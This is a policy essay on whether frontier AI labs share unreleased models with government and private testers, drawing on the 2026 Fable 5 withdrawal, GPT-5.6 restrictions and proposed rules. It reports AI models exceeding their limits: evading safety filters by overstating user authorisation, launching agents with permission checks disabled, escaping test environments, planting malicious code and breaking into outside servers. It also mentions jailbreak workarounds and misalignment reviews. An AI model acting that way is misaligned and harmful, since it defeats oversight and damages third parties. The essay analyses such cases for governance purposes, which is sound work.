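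The largest gap may be models that labs use only internally. Pre-deployment testing is tied to public release, so it doesn't cover a model that is never released. Even models that are released have usually been used inside the lab first. Anthropic reports that, while monitoring internal use, it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very occasionally starting other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish its task. But they happened during internal use, so a test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent them.

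### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. It covers an earlier set of eight commitments, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. These included outside testing of their models and sharing information about risks with governments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares information with the government, and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

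Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
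| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was about 53%, but their scores for sharing information are more relevant here. All 16 got a point for joining a forum where they could share it, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the American institute. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements to give the institute access to their models. Joining a consortium is a much smaller commitment than handing over an unreleased model.

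A company earns even that point for making an agreement, whether or not a test was completed. The method could also miss real cooperation, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves. A company that showed a model to officials without publishing the fact would score zero. They accept this limit and argue that companies making public promises should publish evidence of keeping them. Some of the differences in scores also reflect when companies signed and what they build. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, and several of the others build few frontier models of their own.

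Companies scored especially low on protecting their models' weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give two averages, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores they describe. The scores may be low partly because companies sensibly keep security details secret.

### What can outsiders infer from a refusal?

The unravelling argument should apply better to the few frontier labs than to the many firms that handle personal data. If a lab usually shares its models and then withholds one, people may suspect it has something to hide.

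The evidence on Mythos 5.1 mostly suggests that Anthropic was not trying to keep outsiders away from the model. It let several private organisations test the model or its Fable version, including METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. One security firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic also published some unflattering results, though a company can choose which bad news to publish. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 break out of its test environment to read files.

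UK AISI's earlier findings could have been a reason to delay giving it the next model. Weeks before the launch, the institute had reported the unauthorised actions in its July cyber tests, nearly all of them by Mythos 5. Ticong adds that they occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, but a human rejected it. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. That pause might explain a delay, but Anthropic has not linked the two events, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted at the time.

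The White House request is the best available explanation for why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. It fits reports that American organisations had access, and the request also applied to OpenAI, which had different models and no obvious quarrel with the institute. Anthropic has never confirmed that the request was the reason, so this remains an inference.

A hypothetical example shows how much a request like this weakens the signal from a refusal. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious problem that the lab would rather hide. Labs withhold 12 of those 20, along with 4 of the 80 sound models because of tight schedules. An outsider who hears that a lab refused to share a model should then put the chance of a serious problem at 12 in 16, or 75%.

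Now a government asks labs to withhold half of the models they would otherwise have shared, regardless of safety. That adds 4 models with serious problems and 38 without. Labs then withhold 58 models, of which 16, or about 28%, have a serious problem. The outsider would have estimated 20% before hearing of any refusal, so learning that a lab has refused is now almost useless. A lab that is hiding a problem can also cite the government's request as its reason for withholding the model.

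Agreeing to a test is also weak evidence that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have tested. Any lab that shares a model should therefore expect testers to find some problems, and even a careful lab might refuse to share one if it feared a leak or a delay.

A refusal would be more worrying if the lab normally shared its models, withheld this one from private testers as well as the British and American institutes, and did so without a government asking it to. For most of the models in the table, outsiders don't know enough about who had access to tell whether this happened.

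## Do frontier labs face the same incentives?

A frontier lab has stronger reasons to show its plans to officials than most firms that handle personal data. Huge numbers of people probe a new model as soon as it is public, so a lab can't expect the model's faults to stay hidden for long. Government testers also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a lab would struggle to buy. But labs are racing one another, so delay hurts them more than it hurts those other firms. And in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found that the US government would restrict models they had already shown it.

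### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic was on bad terms with the Trump administration well before releasing Fable 5. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that no American business had received that label before.

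A second dispute concerned Claude Mythos Preview, the April model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Officials approved a list of 111 more organisations that Anthropic planned to give access. The company then told them it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic ended its access when they asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

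Much of this second story comes from anonymous sources cited by The Washington Post. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. That matters because the story makes Amazon's part in what followed look smaller.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because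 of the danger to banks. At least five other companies called senior officials.

Anthropic and the government give different accounts of Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Officials said they had already spent hours that day trying to persuade it to withdraw the new model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Both sides agree that they talked and that Anthropic didn't think the problem justified a withdrawal.

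The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The department required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, because American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

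Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

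The case for the restriction is that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users can easily get around the safeguards, the public version is dangerous too. That is right in principle, but the danger depends on how much of the model's dangerous ability a particular workaround unlocks. The published evidence suggests that the workaround in this case unlocked very little, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

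Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The company then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 full days offline.

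### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It had been working with the administration on the launch since before the June letter, and the White House had already seen what the model could do. Two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, then asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Techopedia reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

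OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), uses softer wording, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In it, OpenAI also objects to the arrangement, saying it keeps the best tools from people who need them, and calls it a short-term step towards a wider release.

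CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not list the changes, so outsiders can't tell how many made the model safer.

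A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". That is correct under the June executive order, which rules out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI's main rival had just lost its two best models for refusing a request from the same administration, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request it received as an instruction.

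### What did officials learn from the labs?

In Anthropic's case, the information that prompted the letter came from Amazon after the launch. American officials had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, but there is no public sign that they used anything from those tests against the company. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. Amazon may not have been acting entirely on its own, since Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

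Anthropic's list of Mythos customers is closer to a case of a firm being punished for openness. Officials learned about the extra 50 organisations from Anthropic itself, and the news damaged their trust in the company. But they objected to what the company had done, and they might have been angrier if they had found out some other way.

Previewing GPT-5.6 for officials probably led to its restriction. Officials needed to know that the model was about as capable as Mythos before they could ask for a limited release, and OpenAI had shown them that it was. But secrecy would not have helped OpenAI for long, because its launch announcement reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. If OpenAI had kept this capability secret until launch day, it would have risked a recall like Anthropic's instead of a 13-day wait.

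A lab's fear of restriction is distinct from its fear of sharing a model. Suppose a restriction would cost a lab R, and the probability of restriction is s if the lab has shared the model and n if it hasn't. Sharing then adds (s − n)R to the lab's expected costs. If s and n are equal, sharing adds nothing, however large R is. A government that restricts models unpredictably therefore frightens labs without necessarily giving them a reason not to share.

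The June events provide a good deal of evidence about s and very little about n, because both labs had shared their models. They show that cooperation does not protect a lab from restriction, but they don't show that the government punishes labs for sharing, since the Amazon report would have reached officials whether or not Anthropic had let them test the model. Most likely, a restriction can follow whether or not a lab shares its model, though no lab has yet tested this by refusing.

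Politics may also matter more than sharing. In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security specialists, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* could not establish why the government had left the OpenAI model alone, but mentions reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. Similar scores on one benchmark don't show that the models are equally dangerous, but a lab comparing the two cases would find it hard to predict what officials will do next time.

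Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage labs from being open with the government. But when the controls ended, Anthropic promised American officials, at least, wider early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

### The terms of the inequality

The inequality compares the cost of consulting with the expected cost of a problem that surfaces later, and almost every term in it is different for a lab. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it, but for most of the terms it is fairly clear whether they are higher or lower for a lab.

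If any weakness counts as a problem, the chance that a lab's plan has a problem (q) is close to 1, because UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A lab can therefore only hope that its model's faults are minor, whereas a shop with a new customer database can honestly believe that its plan is sound and that consulting would waste everyone's time. Testing a lab's model is less likely to waste time, which makes sharing more attractive.

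The chance that testers spot the problem, r, is below one. Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch, despite all the testing beforehand. The earlier testers may have seen similar tricks and thought them harmless, since they were looking mainly for a universal jailbreak. A lab that shares its model can expect help with broad failures, but narrower ones may still turn up.

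Delay (D) is the term that most obviously favours keeping quiet. Meta and SpaceX's AI company both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 reached the public, so a lab that waits a fortnight may have to compete with newer models. But testing only delays a release if it takes longer than the lab's own final checks. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before the preview, and an outside tester could have tested it during the same weeks. A firm in prior consultation can't save time this way, because it has to finish its assessment before submitting it. Long delays happen when a tester starts late, or when officials ask for more tests after the model is ready.

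The cost of the changes a regulator would impose (L) should be small, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order any. The June events make this less certain, since Lutnick, who sent the export control letter, also runs the department that tests models through CAISI. Any changes may still be fairly cheap. Anthropic dealt with Amazon's technique by adding a classifier in under three weeks, though this annoyed some programmers. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability would probably cost far more.

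Labs differ most from firms that handle personal data in the chance of later detection (p). Few outsiders ever see a firm's customer database, but anyone can attack a public model, and many people do it for a living or for fun. Anthropic wrote in June that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak of its models eventually, and it has set up a programme for researchers to report the ones they find. A lab that stays silent about a weakness like this delays its exposure by a few weeks at most.

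That argument doesn't extend to models a lab uses only internally. No outsider can attack them, and if one misbehaves, the lab's own monitoring may be the only way anyone finds out. For internal models, p could be as low as it is for a database, so labs have much less reason to volunteer information about them.

The firm's loss from detection (F) can be very large. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion from investors and had filed to sell shares to the public when it lost its two best models for 18 days. Herrera and Nolan called the controls "an existential threat", which proved too strong, but few data protection fines could do comparable damage. Sharing the model beforehand did not noticeably reduce the loss, though it may have shortened it, because CAISI already knew the safeguards and could compare the old version with the new one.

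The high p and F together give a lab reason to share a model that is about to go on sale, and they probably outweigh D when the tests fit into the lab's own schedule. That reason is much weaker when testing delays a finished model, and it almost disappears when the lab will never release the model.

### What labs get in return

In their own statements, labs present expertise as the main reason to work with government. Microsoft said it would work with American government scientists to test its systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviors" and to build shared datasets and testing methods, according to a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal. A firm that wants advice on data protection can hire a lawyer who used to work for the regulator, but even Microsoft can't recruit a team with access to classified information about weapons programmes.

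Government contracts are another likely attraction. The week before Microsoft, Google and xAI signed with CAISI in May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. The timing doesn't prove that one depended on the other. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that early access can act as "a moat and a procurement advantage", meaning it helps a lab win government business and keep rivals out. Anthropic doesn't fit this theory well, because it had shared models with American officials since 2024 and still lost federal customers over its contract terms.

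Government testing also gives a lab something to show customers. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Firms in the FCA's sandbox benefit similarly, but the FCA publishes the names of the firms it admits, while readers have only Anthropic's word for what CAISI thought. Administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after the June executive order, according to the Center for AI Safety. An endorsement that nobody can check helps careful labs less, and careless labs more, than one that can be checked.

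Labs may also share models to prevent a compulsory scheme, as the two firms do in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model. The Next Web made this argument about the May agreements, pointing to draft bills that would give CAISI permanent legal powers and let it impose conditions on releases. It also noted a weakness in the argument: an administration that prefers light regulation can't easily threaten strict regulation. The threat became more believable in June. Because there are so few labs, each one's behaviour could affect whether Congress acts.

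Not every lab says it wants to avoid a law. In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process based on technical facts. OpenAI asked for "a repeatable process" for future models. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, since each faced a restriction it couldn't predict or appeal. Still, a lab that expects some kind of control anyway might prefer written rules to a phone call with a 90-minute deadline.

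### Are labs warier of the EU AI Office?

European officials often hear that labs will talk to a safety institute but not to a regulator. RUSI writes that the EU's AI Office might request access to models "but labs are reluctant because it is a regulator". The article gives no example of a refusal and quotes no lab. It also dates from before August 2026, when the office's enforcement powers began, so the office could not yet fine labs for refusing.

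Frontier labs plausibly have the same incentive to avoid regulators that can punish them. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because it can't suspend their licences, whereas the AI Office can fine a lab or have its model withdrawn. Direct evidence would be a lab that refused to give the AI Office a model it had given to UK AISI, or an executive who explained such a decision. No case of either kind appears to be public.

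The indirect evidence is mixed. The EU's cybersecurity agency doesn't enforce the AI Act, yet it waited months for Mythos 5, so having no power over Anthropic evidently doesn't guarantee quick access. Labs have also kept sharing models with CAISI since its parent department banned two of them. The American government is the labs' home government, a large customer and the authority that controls their exports, and any of these could matter more than whether a particular office counts as a regulator. Labs may be wary of the AI Office, but nobody has yet established whether that would be because it can punish them or because it is foreign.

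### Sharing bad news with METR

Private evaluators offer a partial test of this, because they can't punish anyone. METR, the best known of them, has persuaded labs to share more than they publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Meta took part despite having no testing agreement with either the British or the American institute, so it evidently doesn't object to outside scrutiny as such.

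METR deals with secrecy by reading confidential material and then telling the public whether what was withheld matters. In the pilot study, it stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It has used a similar method with Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. METR (2026) also reviewed the company's claims about AI that automates research, and again expected changes.

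In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined part of a report that Anthropic had issued in August. Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

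Anthropic showed METR some examples that it had left out of the published report. Those examples made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since METR could criticise the examples only because Anthropic had shared them. But the review gave Anthropic worse publicity than a lab gets by showing METR nothing. Readers who compare labs by how much criticism they attract will tend to rank the open ones too low. Unravelling should correct this if people are more suspicious of a lab that refuses such reviews than of a lab that gets a bad one, but there is little sign yet that customers are.

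### The OpenAI dismissals

A lab's staff may also have reasons to be careful with an outside evaluator that don't apply to the lab as a whole. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

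The three fired researchers denied it in an open letter a week later. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

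Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He said he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found clear breaches of its policies on sensitive information.

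OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers shared or who received it. The two accounts may overlap, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send. The public evidence therefore doesn't settle whether METR was central to the decision or whether the researchers did anything wrong. It also doesn't show that OpenAI objected to METR's investigation, which had already ended with the publication of a detailed report in late August.

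The firings' effect on other employees could matter even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers wrote that the company's messages about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers are not neutral witnesses, and no survey of the remaining staff exists. But an engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to an evaluator, and evaluators learn a lot from unplanned conversations. NASA's reporting system protects individual pilots who file reports, whereas an agreement between a lab and an evaluator may protect the lab's secrets without making clear to employees what they can safely say.

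### Where the comparison holds

| What matters to the firm | Labs compared with firms facing prior consultation | Labs compared with firms in sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties after sharing | Holds in part: neither has a safe harbour, but the British and American institutes cannot punish a lab themselves | Fails in part: several sandboxes offer some reassurance about enforcement, and labs have none from the US government as a whole |
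| Delay | Holds, and competition makes it worse, though testing can overlap with a lab's own checks | Fails for many start-ups, which need a licence before they can sell anything |
| Faults surfacing without the authority's help | Fails for public models, which outsiders attack at once; holds for models used only internally | Holds in part: real users reveal faults in both, but a sandbox limits how many people are exposed |
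| Expert help | Fails: a firm can hire data protection lawyers, but a lab can't hire classified knowledge | Holds: both get help that they would struggle to find elsewhere |
| Credibility | Fails: the public rarely hears about a consultation | Holds, though CAISI does not publish results that would let customers check a lab's claims |
| Influence over future rules | Fails: one firm among thousands changes nothing, while one lab among a handful might | Mostly fails, for the same reason |
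| Choice of what to show | Holds: the firm writes its own assessment, and the lab decides which models to submit | Holds: the firm chooses which project to enter |

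## Which rules would make labs share models earlier?

Of the five options below, only a legal duty would affect a lab that has already decided not to share its model. The other four make sharing safer, more predictable or more rewarding, so they should work best on labs that are already nearly willing to share. Nobody has measured how any of the five affects frontier labs, and most of the evidence comes from other industries.

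| Option | What it changes for a lab | Evidence that it would bring models in earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate testers from enforcers | Sharing adds less to the risk of restriction | Suggestive, mainly from aviation |
| Safe harbour and confidentiality | Less risk of fines, lawsuits and leaks | Moderate in other fields, none for labs |
| Fixed test periods | The lab can plan around the delay | Weak |
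| Rewards | Sharing brings customers or saves repeat tests | Weak |
| Legal duty | Silence becomes expensive or impossible | Fairly strong in other industries |

### Testers who cannot punish

A government could put its testers in a body with no enforcement powers and forbid them to pass results to enforcement officials, except in an emergency. This would reduce how much sharing a model raises a lab's risk of restriction. Suppose a restriction would cost a lab $100m, and its probability is 10% if the lab doesn't share and 30% if it does. Sharing then adds $20m to the lab's expected costs. If these rules cut the 30% to 15%, sharing would add only $5m.

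Pilots report to NASA under a similar arrangement. Labs have also given extensive access to institutes that can't fine them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let UK AISI and CAISI attack non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide requests in ciphers, and the labs used the results to strengthen their safeguards. But the labs also wanted the institutes' expertise, so this example doesn't show how much the lack of enforcement powers mattered.

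Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus, but may tell only the lab. The lab could still release the model the next morning. Few governments could defend that arrangement in public, so any separation needs an exception for findings this serious, and labs will want to know exactly what it covers.

Anthropic has proposed one such rule in a draft bill that it had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who finds a danger on the second day of a six-week test might therefore not have to tell anyone until the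 test is over. Counting the 72 hours from the discovery instead would fix this.

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, set up in June 2026, can issue an alert when a model presents a concrete risk at EU level. The alert lets the European Commission use its investigative powers (The Next Web, 2026), but the panel can't punish anyone itself.

Any exception to confidentiality weakens the promise to labs, but the promise should still reassure most of them if the threshold for reporting is high and written down in advance. Testers find some weakness in every model, so labs mainly need to know that testers will keep ordinary weaknesses confidential. If a model could start an epidemic, its lab should expect the testers to tell officials.

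In the United States, a new rule for CAISI would not be enough. The center and the export control officials answer to the same secretary, so labs would have little reason to trust a barrier between them.

### Protecting what labs reveal

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed plan for confidential sharing. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the plan reflects some knowledge of what worries labs, and perhaps some sympathy with them.

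Under the plan, a lab would tell only governments how it builds its models, including the training data, computing power and upcoming training runs. It would tell governments, other participating labs and independent experts about dangerous abilities, accidents, near misses and safeguards. If a model was good at writing malware, for example, rival labs would hear about the malware and how to prevent it, but not about the model's design. A lab could also limit the most sensitive reports to one part of government, such as a cybersecurity agency.

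Kolt and colleagues add a principle of reciprocity, under which only labs that contribute information receive any. This gives a lab a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. They also suggest labs could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

To protect a lab's reputation, other labs and outside experts would see some reports without its name, while governments would see the full version. According to the plan, readers might still guess the lab from the tests described. Because there are only a handful of frontier labs, removing the name would probably do little to hide a lab's identity.

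The plan covers only reports, but the same protections could apply to access to the model itself. If participation were part of a wider law, Kolt and colleagues would add a safe harbour against legal liability arising from participation, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They worry that if labs must disclose their test results, some will test less thoroughly to have less bad news to report. A safe harbour would reduce that incentive.

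Self-reporting schemes offer some support for a safe harbour. Cartel members came forward more often once leniency became automatic for the first to confess, and American facilities disclosed more environmental violations when they had immunity. But those firms had already broken the law and mainly feared punishment. A lab with an unreleased model may have broken no law. It has more to fear from a restriction, and no sensible government would promise never to restrict a dangerous model. A safe harbour would therefore protect the lab only from punishment, which is probably the smaller of its two worries.

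Protecting labs that report risks could also shield misconduct. A lab that knows its model helps attackers could report this to obtain protection, then release the model anyway. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Labs would share models earlier if officials promised not to fine a lab on the basis of its own accurate submission, provided that it dealt with the problem before release. The conduct itself would not be protected. Officials could still act on evidence from elsewhere, stop a dangerous release and punish a false report, and injured people could still sue. Aviation reporting and the EU's AI sandboxes limit their protections in similar ways.

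### Knowing how long the test will take

A fixed testing period reduces the cost of delay (D) even if the average test gets no shorter. Suppose a lab's final checks take 30 days and the government tests the model at the same time. A test that always takes 30 days adds no delay. A test that is equally likely to take 10 or 50 days has the same average length, but half the time it holds up the release by 20 days, for an average delay of 10 days. The lab also can't tell its customers the release date in advance.

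The government and the lab would also have to agree in advance on what the lab supplies, who may use it, which risks the testers will examine and how they report the results. They would need a minimum period too, which the executive order of June 2026 doesn't set.

There is little evidence that a known timetable leads firms to consult regulators, since the FDA and the British data protection authority both follow one and only the FDA hears from many firms. The benefit may be larger for labs, because several have complained about uncertainty and a few weeks can matter more when companies are racing each other.

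The history of drug regulation shows the danger of a short review deadline. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze, after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Testers of AI models also face short deadlines, on a smaller scale, as the British and American institutes did with OpenAI's o1.

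Testers can still be thorough under a deadline if the testing period starts only when the lab has supplied everything they need, and if they can extend it once for a stated reason. They could also keep testing after release. The lab would have to report any substantial further training, since otherwise it could submit an early version of the model and sell a much stronger one.

A timetable should also specify when the period begins. Kolt and colleagues ask whether reporting should start a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they don't settle the question. A period tied to the release date is easier to plan around, but an ability threshold would require labs to report a dangerous model earlier, even if they weren't about to release it.

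### Rewards for taking part

Governments buy a lot of AI and could prefer models that an approved body has tested before release. Similarly, the 2025 memorandum *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies use their existing procedures for testing equipment to check whether AI models are reliable and stay under control. The memorandum draws on the work of Apollo Research, a private evaluator that does this kind of testing and so has a stake in the recommendation. It also concerns what the agencies should buy, and a lab could pass such a test months after selling the same model to the public. A purchasing preference would bring testing forward only if it depended on the test being done before public release.

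Britain, the EU and the United States could recognise parts of one another's test results, so that a lab would go through one test of its model's biological abilities instead of three. This would reduce D, and so make labs less tempted to show a model only to their home government. But the governments would have to trust one another's testers, which looked difficult in September, when the White House wanted to see American models before the British did.

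No one has studied whether procurement preferences or recognition make labs share models. A procurement preference is also a weak incentive if a political dispute can end it, as Anthropic's loss of federal customers showed.

Public credit also depends on information that people can trust. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) uses a game model in which news coverage damages the reputations of unsafe developers. Coverage can make safe products more common unless it is unreliable, or safety or access to the news costs too much. The model contains no data on real companies, but it suggests that labs will gain little credit from CAISI's unpublished results.

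Big labs would probably collect most of the rewards. They have lawyers, staff with security clearances and secure computers that officials can run tests on, and some have already helped shape the White House's framework. A small company with a safe model might lose a contract because no tester had time for it. Governments could reduce this advantage by testing for free, reserving testing slots for small developers and applying the preference only to models powerful enough to need a test, though this would take more testers than CAISI has.

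### A duty to submit models

*Certified Safe* sets out how a full licensing system could work, based on the American procedure for approving new types of aircraft. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would develop and show that its security was good enough.

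While the company trained the model, the regulator would monitor the training and list the requirements for release. For each requirement, the company would propose an experiment to show that it had been met. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the company succeeded, the regulator would give it a document stating how it could release the model and which precautions it had to continue.

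A company would legally need permission to train or sell the model, so it couldn't avoid the regulator by staying silent. The regulator would also learn about a dangerous ability while the company could still change the training. But according to the proposal itself, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, or reliable experiments to test each one, so an AI inspector would know much less about what makes a model safe than an aircraft inspector knows about what makes a wing safe.

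Members of Congress proposed several versions of these rules in 2026, some stricter than others, but none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests? | What must happen before release? |
|---|---|---|
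| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The model meets government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government approves the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model |

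The FRONTIER Act has become tougher. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, objected that an earlier version let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. ARI also objected that it overrode state laws immediately, even though its private testing market would take years to set up. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. A Senate draft reported in September would have overridden them in exchange for a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

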